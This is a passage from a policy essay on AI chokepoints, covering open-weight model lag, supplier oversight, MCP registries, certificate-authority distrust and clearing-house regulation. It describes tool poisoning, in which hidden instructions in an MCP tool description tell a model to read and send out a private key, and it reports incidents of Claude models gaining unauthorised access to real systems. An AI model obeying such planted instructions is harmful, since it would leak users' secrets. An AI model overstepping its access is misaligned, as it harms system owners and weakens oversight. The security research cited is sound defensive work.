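With a lag of this length, refusing service mostly delays misuse, and the value of the delay depends on what people can do in the meantime. Suppose that software makers use the best closed model to fix half of their remaining security holes every two months. If attackers get a comparable model after three months, about 35% of the holes will still be open; after six and a half months, only about 11% will be. For other kinds of misuse, there is much less to repair. People get hardly any better at recognising a convincing fraudulent email in three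 months, so the delay postpones the harm without reducing it much.

With Mythos Preview, defenders had about four months before GLM-5.3 came out in August. It is unclear whether that was enough. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found still had to be fixed, and October brought a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees this wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also notes that more people and resources are going into patching, so some of the disclosures may show that defenders are using their time well.

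Some critics think the restriction was pointless or even harmful. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already caught up too much for limits on closed models to matter. Saxe objects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the limits kept the best model from defenders while attackers were gaining access to models nearly as good. Saxe's criticism seems to me the more serious, since defenders outside Project Glasswing had to wait as long as attackers did.

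The best reply is that developers of open-weight models can still act before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These steps were voluntary, and two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months. American and British regulators have little power over either company. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, so a US rule that delayed only American releases would currently leave the overall lag unchanged.

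Control over computing can fill part of the gap. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so most users will rent the model from a hosting company, which can refuse them. But GLM-5.3, the stronger concern for cybersecurity, has only 320 billion parameters, which take up 160 gigabytes at the same precision, and it can run on a single large server. Saxe expects an underground market in hosted open-weight models to develop. Sastry and colleagues had already listed dangerous models that need little computing among the limits of their approach.

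### What a supplier cannot see

A supplier sees the requests it receives but usually not what happens afterwards. When an employer asks a model to score a CV, the developer does not learn whether the applicant was suitable or whether ten other employers rejected the same person. Intentions are also difficult to judge. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in, for example, after receiving requests that looked like an attacker's.

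Intermediaries can also make it harder for a developer to see how its models are used. When ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft, for example, OpenAI may know less about the use than Microsoft does. Sarah Cen, whose team built the map of AI organisations, said in a 2025 talk, *AI Supply Chains: An Emerging Ecosystem of AI Dependencies*, that confidentiality clauses hide a lot of information, and that organisations disclose different things about the same relationship in different places. A supervisor who relies on public documents will therefore miss some dependencies, including private deals that may be important.

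This objection holds for any single firm, but a supervisor can combine information from several. The supplier knows about patterns across its customers, while the bank knows what happened to its own customers. A supervisor with the power to question both could connect a burst of odd requests at the supplier with a series of bad decisions at the bank. Suppliers can also demand more information where the danger is greatest. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are most capable of finding and exploiting security flaws.

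More monitoring can threaten privacy and leak commercial secrets, which Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of governing computing power. They recommend technical methods that let overseers check what they need without seeing everything. More simply, model suppliers could report the number and type of misuse cases to a supervisor and leave out customers' text unless an investigation requires it. Without some such limit, a bank with sensitive records has good reason to switch to an open-weight model, and the supplier can then no longer monitor the bank's use.

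### Regulatory capture

Concentration can make a regulator more likely to be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Suppose weakening a rule would save an industry $1 billion, shared equally among its firms. In an industry of five firms, each would gain $200 million and have a strong reason to lobby, while in an industry of a thousand, each would gain $1 million and might leave the lobbying to others. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its position.

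There is little evidence about capture in AI specifically. Cen and colleagues mention it as a concern but do not study a case. However, it is easy to find advice from AI companies that would benefit if governments took it. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills, and Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3 followed in September. Both companies sell closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones. Their warnings may well be correct, but a regulator without technical staff would have trouble checking them. Sim and colleagues say governments need to be able to resist well-funded firms that present commercial interests as matters of national security.

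In-house expertise is the most practical protection. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's. Independent testing is easier with open-weight models, which government testers can download. For closed models, they need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. Companies sometimes arrange outside scrutiny themselves. After reporting three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. Such reviews are useful, but a company that chooses its own reviewer could choose a lenient one.

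Breaking up the industry would not necessarily prevent regulatory capture, because small firms can lobby through a trade association. Journalists and legislators may also find it easier to watch a regulator that oversees nine suppliers than one that oversees thousands, because they can follow how it treats each company.

### Abuse of the power to refuse

Both suppliers and governments can misuse the power to cut off access. A supplier might use it against a competitor, which is why Anthropic's sudden cut to Windsurf's access, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company, attracted suspicion. A government might use it to punish a company that disagrees with it. In the US order against Anthropic in February 2026, the government refused to be a customer rather than refusing to supply a service, but the order shows how quickly a political dispute can affect an entire government's AI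 systems. Even a well-intentioned restriction can involve a private company exercising a lot of power. In Project Glasswing, a company decided which defenders to trust with a model that could affect everyone's security.

Sastry and colleagues treat the centralisation of power as a serious risk of their own proposals. To limit it, they propose exempting small-scale computing, using advance controls only for risks that justify them, reviewing the controls periodically and adding procedural safeguards. One mechanism they explore would require several parties to agree before a risky training run could go ahead. Similar rules could require a supplier or government to give notice and reasons, get a second body's approval and allow an appeal before refusing service. In an emergency, the appeal would have to come afterwards, which may be too late for some customers. For example, the State Department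 had already replaced Claude by the time a court blocked the order against Anthropic.

Overusing this power also weakens it. Sim and colleagues advise countries that control a chokepoint to keep their leverage as a deterrent, within alliances, and not to use it routinely. The same advice suits model suppliers, because every legitimate customer they turn away has a reason to keep an open-weight model ready, as Hugging Face now recommends. Open-weight models make attackers harder to stop, but they also limit what a supplier can do to an innocent customer. A bank that unfairly lost access today could switch to an open-weight model about three months behind the best, after testing it.

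## Can protocol registries and model hubs act as gatekeepers?

Protocol registries and model hubs can so far act as gatekeepers only to a limited extent. They can remove a harmful tool or model so that new users no longer find it there, but people who already have it can usually keep using it. Removal would have much more effect if users' software blocked whatever the registry or hub had removed. Web browsers already work this way, warning users away from any site whose security certificate comes from an issuer the browser does not trust. Browser makers have used this power to drive large issuers out of the business.

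### How an agent connects to a tool

Developers who use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) call a program that offers tools an MCP server, and an application that uses them, such as Claude or ChatGPT, a host. Suppose a bank employee wants an AI assistant to look up exchange rates. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe roughly these steps:

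1. The employee finds a suitable server, often in an online directory, and adds it to the host's settings. The entry holds either a command that starts the server on the employee's own computer or the web address of a remote server.
2. The host asks the server for a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in plain language and the details it needs.
3. The employee asks for the dollar rate. The host sends the question to the model along with the list of tools.
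4. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, in this case the two currencies.
5. The host sends the request to the server, after asking the employee for permission unless someone has turned that off.
6. The server returns the rate, and the model writes the answer.

The official MCP registry matters only in step 1, and usually only indirectly. It opened in September 2025 as a catalogue of publicly available servers and is still in preview. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, marketplaces are supposed to copy its entries, and hosts should consult those marketplaces instead of the registry. Steps 2 to 6 do not involve the registry, so removing a server from it does not disconnect anyone. The employee could also have bypassed the registry by copying the server's address from a website.

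### What the registry checks and removes

Publishers must prove their identity before listing a server. A developer who signs in as "alice" on the code-sharing site GitHub may publish under names that begin with io.github.alice. To use names beginning with com.example, a company must show that it controls example.com by adding a record to the domain's settings or placing a file on its website. Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* explains that if the server comes as a package from a public index, the package must contain the server's registry name. This stops people from listing someone else's package as their own.

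These checks establish who published a server but not whether it is safe, and an attacker can open a GitHub account in minutes. The registry leaves security scanning to the package indexes and the marketplaces that copy its entries. This creates a gap for remote servers, which may have no package to scan. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole registry in August 2026 and found that about 27% of version records listed no package.

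Anyone can report a server to the MCP Registry's maintainers. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. They normally remove a server by changing its status to "deleted" and leave the entry readable. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* notes that marketplaces can then drop their own copies, but they don't have to. The moderation policy tells users to expect "minimal-to-no moderation".

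The registry also has few people available to do more. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The foundation reported having 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its board controls the budget but not the protocol's technical direction. Under the protocol project's rules, two lead maintainers can veto any technical decision, and they appoint the core maintainers. All the lead and core maintainers serve as individuals, although they include employees of Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI.

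A separate working group runs the registry. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, from April 2026, lists four members. The two who lead the group work for the start-ups PulseMCP and Stacklok. The group meets for half an hour a week, and the charter rules out ranking servers for users. Four people could not inspect the 21,643 servers that Kraishan counted, and the group would need the core maintainers' approval to take on a wider role.

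### Package indexes and model hubs

PyPI, the Python package store, has more control because it holds the packages themselves. It receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies heavily on outside researchers to scan them. Administrators investigating a suspicious project can quarantine it so that users can't easily install it, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024). In 2025 PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% within four hours and 92% within a day.

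Four hours is quick for a small team, but at the rate people downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM, it would have meant almost 190,000 downloads. PyPI has since begun refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old, which stops someone with stolen credentials from adding a malicious file to an old version that cautious firms had pinned. But PyPI cannot uninstall copies that firms already have.

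Hugging Face scans the files uploaded to its hub for ordinary malware, leaked passwords, and dangerous code in "pickle" files, an older model format that can run a program when the file is opened. Users see a warning beside a suspicious file but can generally still download it. By April 2025 Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub, had checked 1.41 million collections of files and found unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models. That is just under 4%, though many of these were probably harmless.

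Scanners also miss some malicious models. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two that had got past Hugging Face's scanner, and Hugging Face removed them within a day of hearing about them. A change to PyTorch, which many people use to open these files, may have done more good. Since January 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked pickle files from running arbitrary code, which protects users wherever they got the file.

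Removing a model from a hub can break programs that depend on it without making the model unavailable. In August 2024 the start-up Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working, but other users soon uploaded the same files to the hub under a different name.

### What surveys of tool servers found

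Researchers have found many carelessly built MCP servers and very few that are clearly malicious. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry, and the scanner flagged 1,373, or 9.6%, for accepting connections without proper access checks. Kraishan examined 42 of these warnings by hand and found that 30 were right, which reduces the estimate to 6.8%. A similar correction lowers the share of servers with any serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%, or roughly 1,100 servers.

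Tests of running servers support the same conclusion. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 414 servers had 68 vulnerabilities in July 2026, and that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of controlling access. Some may not need it, since a server that only reports the weather has little to protect. Few of these weaknesses reach the public catalogue of software flaws, so a bank that relied on it would miss most of them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) could confirm only 24 MCP entries in the catalogue by February 2026.

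Researchers worry most about tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model. For example, the description of a tool for adding numbers might include an instruction to first read a private key from the user's computer and include it in the request. Li and Gao tested this attack on ten combinations of hosts and 2025 models, and every combination obeyed at least one type of hidden instruction in some of the trials. Tool poisoning seems rare outside the laboratory. When Li and Gao examined servers from four public directories in 2025, they found 833 with exploitable vulnerabilities but only 18 with suspicious descriptions. Kraishan found no poisoned descriptions, though a scanner that looks for known patterns would miss well-disguised ones.

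A harmless server can also turn malicious later. The package postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email, went through fifteen clean versions before its publisher added a line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. The security company Koi exposed it in September 2025 and the publisher deleted the package, but the deletion didn't protect people who had already installed it.

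Checks at publication cannot prevent this, and the registry would have trouble detecting it because it keeps no record of what each server's tools do and so cannot detect when they change. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had moved to a different host address under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Li and Gao found a similar weakness in the older directories, where 212 dead entries pointed to GitHub accounts that an attacker could have re-registered.

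### How browser makers withdraw trust

When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the authorities they trust, and a browser shows a full-page warning if a certificate does not trace back to a listed authority. A browser maker can therefore make an authority's certificates almost worthless by removing that authority from its list.

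The first major case began in July 2011, when an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not disclose it. In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in record of Google's genuine keys. Investigators later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, so someone may have been reading the email of people at those addresses.

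Browser makers began to block DigiNotar within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had used DigiNotar certificates for its websites and had to replace them quickly. Mozilla briefly exempted them, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request. Both measures kept public services working but also prolonged the use of certificates from a company that had lost control of its systems.

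Symantec was much larger, with about 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015. By then Google had set up public logs in which anyone could look for suspicious certificates. The logs exposed unauthorised test certificates that Symantec's staff had issued for Google's addresses, and in January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty and that Google was exaggerating.

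Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October, more than a year after Google had settled on the plan. Mozilla postponed its own final step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites had still not replaced their certificates, and their visitors would have seen warnings. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

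Entrust lost its place in 2024 without any known attack. Google cited years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust had, for example, been slow to cancel more than 20,000 certificates that broke a technical rule. This time Chrome rejected only certificates issued after a date in November 2024 and accepted older ones until they expired. Website owners bought their next certificate elsewhere, and most visitors noticed nothing. Rejecting only new certificates works for a careless authority, but it would have been useless against DigiNotar, whose false certificates already existed.

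### When does a registry govern?

A registry can act as a gatekeeper only if clients, the programs that connect to what it lists, refuse anything unlisted. If DigiNotar had only been removed from a web page of recommended certificate authorities, browsers would have kept accepting its false certificates. The MCP registry has roughly the same limitation today, because a host that has added a server does not need to check the registry again.

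A registry can influence publishers even if only a few large clients enforce its listings. Chrome handles roughly two-thirds of web browsing, so hardly any business can use a certificate that Chrome rejects, even if every other browser accepts it. Similarly, if ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all refused unlisted servers, most makers of public tools would have to meet the registry's conditions, but the refusals would protect only those products' users.

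A host would also need to check more than a server's name. Kraishan recommends that the registry record each version of a server's tools, and that hosts ask users for consent again when a server moves to a new address. Until then, a host can remember the address the user first approved and warn if it changes. But too many warnings would teach people to click through them, and about half of the servers with several versions had changed their description, packages or address, often within a day.

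Firms can enforce their own lists of approved tools without waiting for the hosts. The protocol version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July puts the tool's name in a header, a label at the start of each request, so a bank's gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the message. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project also designed the registry so that companies could build private registries from its entries. A bank could list only the servers it has tested and block all others. Tools that staff run outside the gateway would escape this control, so the bank would also have to restrict what staff can install.

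### The danger of a private gatekeeper

The companies best placed to enforce a public list have conflicts of interest. Google runs both Chrome and a certificate authority, so it helps decide which of its competitors may stay in business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would be in a similar position if their hosts refused unlisted servers, because they also sell tools and could find reasons to exclude a rival's. If hosts trusted a registry completely, an attacker who broke into it could also block legitimate tools on all of them.

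Several things limit abuse in the browser case. Four companies keep separate lists, much of the evidence is in public logs, and Google and Mozilla publish their reasons. A website can also replace a certificate within hours, often for free, so it can usually stay online if browsers stop trusting the authority that issued it. An MCP server that holds a firm's customer records would be much harder to replace. Governments can also overrule browser makers. In 2024 the European Union adopted rules that require browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities approved by its member states, although many security researchers had warned that this could make it harder to remove an authority that behaved like DigiNotar.

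Another option is to have many catalogues instead of one. The *ARD Specification*, for example, proposes a common way for AI applications to search for tools across different catalogues. This would make it harder for one company to shut out a competitor, but a malicious server removed from one catalogue could stay in the others.

How much power a gatekeeper needs depends on what clients block. If they block only servers that the registry has confirmed as malware, the gatekeeper can do little to favour its friends, but an attacker can return under a new name. Blocking everything the registry has not approved makes things harder for attackers, but also for newcomers with honest tools. For the general public, blocking only confirmed malware seems the better choice, at least while four people run the registry. A bank can reasonably require approval for every tool on its own systems, because others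 can still use the tools it rejects.

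## What does the regulation of financial market infrastructure show?

The shared systems that clear, settle and record payments and trades have seldom failed. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments trusted them enough to deliberately move more business into them, and then regulated them more strictly. Supporters of oversight at AI chokepoints can reasonably cite this record. But much of these systems' safety comes from collateral and loss-sharing, which AI suppliers lack. The evidence is also weakest for the rules that AI regulators could most easily copy.

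### How a central counterparty works

A central counterparty, or clearing house, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Suppose firm A owes B €100 million, B owes C €80 million and C owes A €90 million. If they pay each other directly, €270 million changes hands. With a clearing house, each firm settles a single balance. A pays in €10 million (100 − 90), C pays in €10 million (90 − 80), and B receives €20 million (100 − 80). This cancelling of opposite debts is called netting.

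If A goes bankrupt before paying and there is no clearing house, B could lose €100 million and might then be unable to pay C. With a clearing house, the shortfall is only €10 million, but the clearing house has to cover it because it still owes B the full €20 million.

A clearing house collects money in advance in case a member (a firm that trades directly through it) stops paying. *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (Cross, 2021), an article from Australia's central bank, describes two kinds of payment, or margin. Many of the contracts are derivatives, whose value depends on the price of something else, such as sugar or an interest rate. Variation margin settles the gains and losses as that price moves, usually every day. Initial margin is collateral that each member deposits in case it stops paying and the clearing house has to get rid of its contracts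 at a loss. Members also pay into a shared default fund, which should be large enough to cover the failure of the largest member or the two largest.

Losses then fall in a fixed order. Suppose a member defaults and closing its contracts costs the clearing house €60 million. With invented amounts, a typical sequence would be:

1. The defaulter's initial margin covers €40 million.
2. The defaulter's own share of the default fund covers €5 million.
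3. A slice of the clearing house's capital covers €5 million.
4. The surviving members' shares of the fund cover the last €10 million.

If the money runs out, many clearing houses can demand more from the surviving members or, as a last resort, cancel contracts. This order of losses gives members and the clearing house a reason to be careful, because a member that takes big risks loses its own money first, and a clearing house that sets margin too low loses some of its capital before the other members pay anything.

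### When a clearing house reduces risk

In 2009, G20 leaders agreed to make central clearing compulsory for standardised derivatives that banks had traded directly with one another. By 2018, clearing houses handled almost two-thirds of such contracts on interest rates, according to *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018), a BIS article.

However, moving trades to a clearing house doesn't always reduce risk. Suppose A owes B €50 million on interest-rate contracts, while B owes A €50 million on credit derivatives. The debts cancel. If only the credit derivatives move to a clearing house, the debts no longer cancel. B owes the clearing house €50 million, the clearing house owes A €50 million, and A still owes B €50 million.

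*Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2011) shows when this effect outweighs the benefits of netting. In the simplest version of the model, N identical firms trade K equally risky classes of derivative with one another. The amount one firm will owe another in any class is normally distributed with a mean of zero and is independent of all the other amounts owed. A firm's exposure is the amount it could lose if others defaulted, before counting collateral.

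When a firm nets K independent classes against one counterparty, its average exposure grows with √K, not K, because some debts cancel. Leaving out a constant that appears in every term, a firm's average exposure to all N − 1 others is:

- (N − 1)√K without a clearing house
- (N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1) if one class moves to a clearing house

The term √(N − 1) is the firm's exposure to the clearing house, which nets the firm's trades with all other firms, but only in that class. Clearing lowers average exposure if the second expression is smaller than the first, which simplifies to K < N² ÷ (4(N − 1)).

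With 12 firms, the limit is 144 ÷ 44, or about 3.3 classes. Clearing one class therefore reduces exposure slightly if the firms trade three classes, but increases it if they trade four.

| Arrangement (12 firms) | Average exposure, 3 classes | Average exposure, 4 classes |
|---|---|---|
| No clearing house | 19.1 | 22.0 |
| One class cleared | 18.9 | 22.4 |
| Each class in its own clearing house | 9.9 | 13.3 |
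| All classes in a single clearing house | 5.7 | 6.6 |

The last two rows show a benefit of concentration that doesn't depend on supervision. With four classes, separate clearing houses cut exposure by about 40%, while a single one cuts it by about 70%. Duffie and Zhu prove that combining the classes always cuts exposure more than splitting them.

In real markets, interest-rate derivatives are a much larger class than most others, so clearing them alone is more likely to help than the model's formula suggests. Collateral also makes a given exposure less dangerous. Garratt and Zimmerman extended the analysis to more realistic patterns of trading in *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* They found that clearing one class raises both the average exposure and its variance when a few dealers trade many classes. In some intermediate cases the average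 rises but the variance falls, and a regulator worried mainly about rare disasters might accept that trade-off.

### The eight utilities that the United States designated

The US rules for these hubs come from Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis. It covers "financial market utilities", which are organisations that run systems for transferring, clearing or settling payments and trades among financial institutions. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, may designate a utility as systemically important if its failure or disruption could spread serious liquidity or credit problems and so threaten US financial stability. Two-thirds of the council's members, including the Treasury secretary, must agree.

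The council has to consider the value of the transactions a utility processes, its exposure to the firms that use it, its links with other utilities, and the damage that a failure or disruption would do. It may also consider other factors. In 2012 it unanimously designated eight utilities, none of which asked for a hearing within the 30 days allowed.

| Utility | Main business | Lead supervisor |
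|---|---|---|
| CHIPS (run by The Clearing House Payments Company) | Large dollar payments | Federal Reserve |
| CLS Bank | Foreign exchange settlement | Federal Reserve |
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | Clearing futures and other derivatives | Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) |
| ICE Clear Credit | Clearing credit derivatives | CFTC |
| Depository Trust Company | Holding and transferring securities | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
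| Fixed Income Clearing Corporation | Clearing government and mortgage bonds | SEC |
| National Securities Clearing Corporation | Clearing share trades | SEC |
| Options Clearing Corporation | Clearing options | SEC |

The council's reasons for including CHIPS are relevant to AI because CHIPS is not a clearing house and does not guarantee payments. FSOC's *Designation of Systemically Important Financial Market Utilities* (2012) reports that CHIPS then settled $1.6 trillion a day for 52 banks. If CHIPS broke down, those banks could in principle use Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's own payment system. But CHIPS nets payments, so its banks need relatively little cash to settle them. On Fedwire they would need far more, and some might delay payments until others had paid them. A substitute can thus be inadequate when everyone needs it at once, which may also be true of rival AI suppliers.

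### What designated utilities must do and what they receive

Title VIII, published in the U.S. Code (2010), requires the lead supervisor of a designated utility to examine the utility at least once a year. The supervisor may also examine outside companies that provide services integral to the utility. The utility must give 60 days' notice of any change to its rules or operations that could materially affect its risks, and it may not make the change if the supervisor objects. The supervisor can take another 60 days to review a novel or complex change. In an emergency, the utility may make the change first and report it within 24 hours.

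The Federal Reserve can join an examination led by another agency. If the Fed recommends enforcement and the agency refuses, the Fed can take the matter to the council, which can order the agency to act. A second regulator with this power makes it harder for a utility to capture its supervisor, though both regulators could still be too lenient.

Most of the detailed standards follow the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, which international committees of central banks and securities regulators published in April 2012. The topics covered include governance, collateral, defaults and technical breakdowns. National authorities have to turn the principles into binding rules. The Federal Reserve's version contains 23 standards and applies to CHIPS and CLS Bank.

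Among other things, each of the two must have a second site exposed to different risks from the first. Its plans must be designed to restart critical systems within two hours and to complete the day's settlement even in extreme circumstances, and it must test them at least once a year. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Market Utilities* (2024) tightened the requirements on testing, continuity planning and outside suppliers, and added a duty to report incidents. The agency said it did this partly because attacks through suppliers had become more common.

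Designation also brings privileges. The Federal Reserve may let a designated utility hold an account with it and earn interest on the balance. It may also lend to the utility in "unusual or exigent circumstances", if a majority of its governors agree and the utility shows that it cannot get enough credit from banks.

### Reviews of the list

The eight utilities have stayed on the list since 2012, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* notes. The use of the council's separate power over nonbank financial companies, such as large insurers, has been much less stable. The council designated four such companies and had released all of them by 2018, and each recent administration has rewritten the guidance on when to use the power.

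The latest proposal came on 25 March 2026. According to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), it would largely restore the approach of the first Trump administration, under which the council tries to address risky activities across a market before it singles out a company. It would also set more conditions for designating a company. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) adds that the council would, for the first time, consider obstacles to economic growth when identifying risks to financial stability. The proposal does not apply to utilities, so it does not mean that Washington is giving up supervision of clearing houses.

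The council has also been reviewing the utilities. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2024) mentions a review of the eight utilities, and a readout that Mondo Visione republished shows that staff reported on a periodic review again in May 2026. At its September 2025 meeting, FSOC (2025) heard about an exercise simulating trouble at market infrastructure. In December, FSOC (2025) made AI one of its four main workstreams.

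Petrou argues in *Why FSOC Is Right to Revisit FMU Designation* that a review is overdue because important functions have moved to companies that are not on the list of designated firms. For example, ICE owns the designated clearing house for credit derivatives. When it bought the software company Black Knight, it also gained control of systems that much of the US mortgage market needs, which the clearing house's designation does not cover. A fixed list would go out of date even sooner in AI, where Llama lost most of its share of new derivative models on Hugging Face in about eighteen months.

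### Lehman's default and one electricity trader's

Clearing houses passed their best-known test in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Lehman had 66,390 interest-rate swaps at LCH.Clearnet in London. A swap typically exchanges fixed interest payments for variable ones on an agreed sum, and the agreed sums came to $9 trillion. (Nobody could have lost $9 trillion, since the parties exchange only the interest.)

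LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) reports that experienced traders, whom other banks had already chosen to help in a default, joined the clearing house's staff on 15 September. They made new trades to offset the risk in Lehman's portfolio, reviewed it daily, and auctioned it currency by currency between 24 September and 3 October. Lehman's margin covered all the losses, with about two-thirds left over, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). Lehman also had derivatives at other clearing houses around the world, and all but one dealt with them within weeks without using up Lehman's collateral.

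Ten years later, a single Norwegian trader, Einar Aas, caused more trouble. He had bet through Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. They moved apart, and on 10 September 2018 he could not pay a margin call in full. Nasdaq declared a default the next morning and auctioned his position to four members. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral. Nasdaq's capital covered the first €7 million, and the other members' default fund covered the remaining €107 million, nearly two-thirds of the fund's €166 million.

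Nasdaq had halved the margin on the position because it assumed the two prices would keep moving together. It also charged nothing extra for the position's size, although Aas held a large part of a shrinking market and would be hard to replace. Lehman's portfolio was far bigger, but it was better balanced and belonged to an even larger market, so it could be sold at auction. A supervisor should therefore consider both a firm's size and how easily others could take over its business if it failed.

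Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, investigated Nasdaq Clearing and cited serious deficiencies, including margin calls that were too small (*Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*). It fined the company 300 million kronor, which an appeal court cut to 250 million. But Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not established whether an error in the margin calculation caused the 2018 loss.

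These two cases don't show that the stricter rules adopted after 2008 made clearing safer. LCH's successful handling of Lehman's default in 2008 is evidence for careful preparation and ample collateral rather than for Title VIII, which Congress passed two years later. Nasdaq's members lost money after Europe had introduced its stricter rules, though the rules may have limited the damage, since the default fund absorbed the loss and the clearing house survived. The post-2008 rules may also have prevented other losses that nobody knows about.

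### Three clearing houses that failed

BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts only three outright clearing house failures in the previous fifty years, in Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong. It also lists several close calls, including a 2013 trading error at a small Korean broker that cost the other members of its clearing house more than $40 million.

The Paris clearing house handled sugar futures, contracts to trade sugar later at a price fixed now. Sugar prices rose sixfold in the year to November 1974, and one member, Nataf, increased its share of open positions from 9% to 56%, mostly on behalf of about 600 small investors. When prices fell, Nataf stopped meeting its margin calls. By 25 November it was technically in default, but the clearing house let it keep trading for another week. The clearing house had no default fund, so any loss beyond Nataf's margin would fall on its own capital.

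Bignon and Vuillemey argue in *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* that the clearing house had an incentive to gamble. Suppose it has €10 million of capital and would lose all of it by acting today. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that prices recover and nobody loses money, and a 50% chance that the loss grows to €50 million. Waiting raises the expected total loss from €10 million to €25 million. But the owners can lose no more than €10 million, so their expected loss falls to €5 million, while members and creditors bear the extra risk.

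On 2 December the French commerce minister agreed to close the market. The clearing house then tried to settle every contract at the average price of the previous twenty trading days, which was high enough to erase Nataf's default on paper. Traders who had bet on falling prices objected and offered to take over Nataf's position at the latest market price. The clearing house refused, although accepting would have cost it less than a third of its capital. In June 1975 a court ruled that the minister had closed the market unlawfully, and the clearing house never reopened. Bignon and Vuillemey think the clearing house had taken advantage of the minister's poor knowledge of its rules.

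In Kuala Lumpur in 1984, the clearing house noticed that one trader had made very large bets against palm oil, and asked the trader's broker to cut back. The trader went to five other brokers, and all six later defaulted. Some of the board members who could have intervened earlier reportedly held palm oil positions themselves. In Hong Kong, the initial margin on share-index futures was about 8% of their value when the index fell 11% on 19 October 1987. Nearly 30% of the margin due went unpaid, and this shortfall exceeded the guarantee company's resources. The exchange reopened a week later, helped by a HK$2 billion rescue.

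Cross identifies weak supervision in all three clearing house failures. The main Malaysian regulator had no real powers, and Hong Kong's government had ignored its regulators' requests for more resources. This fits the argument for expert supervision, but three cases are few, and other clearing houses of the time may have survived despite weak supervisors. All three also had other serious faults, notably too little money to absorb a large default. Concentration alone does not explain the failures well either, because other sugar clearing houses survived 1974 and no others failed in the 1987 crash.

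### Designation and moral hazard

People take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss, a problem called moral hazard. If traders believe the government would rescue a designated utility, they have less reason to check whether it is well run. The utility might then compete for business by asking for less collateral. Bignon and Vuillemey note that clearing houses are becoming "too important to fail", since a single one in London handles interest-rate derivatives with a total face value in the hundreds of trillions of dollars.

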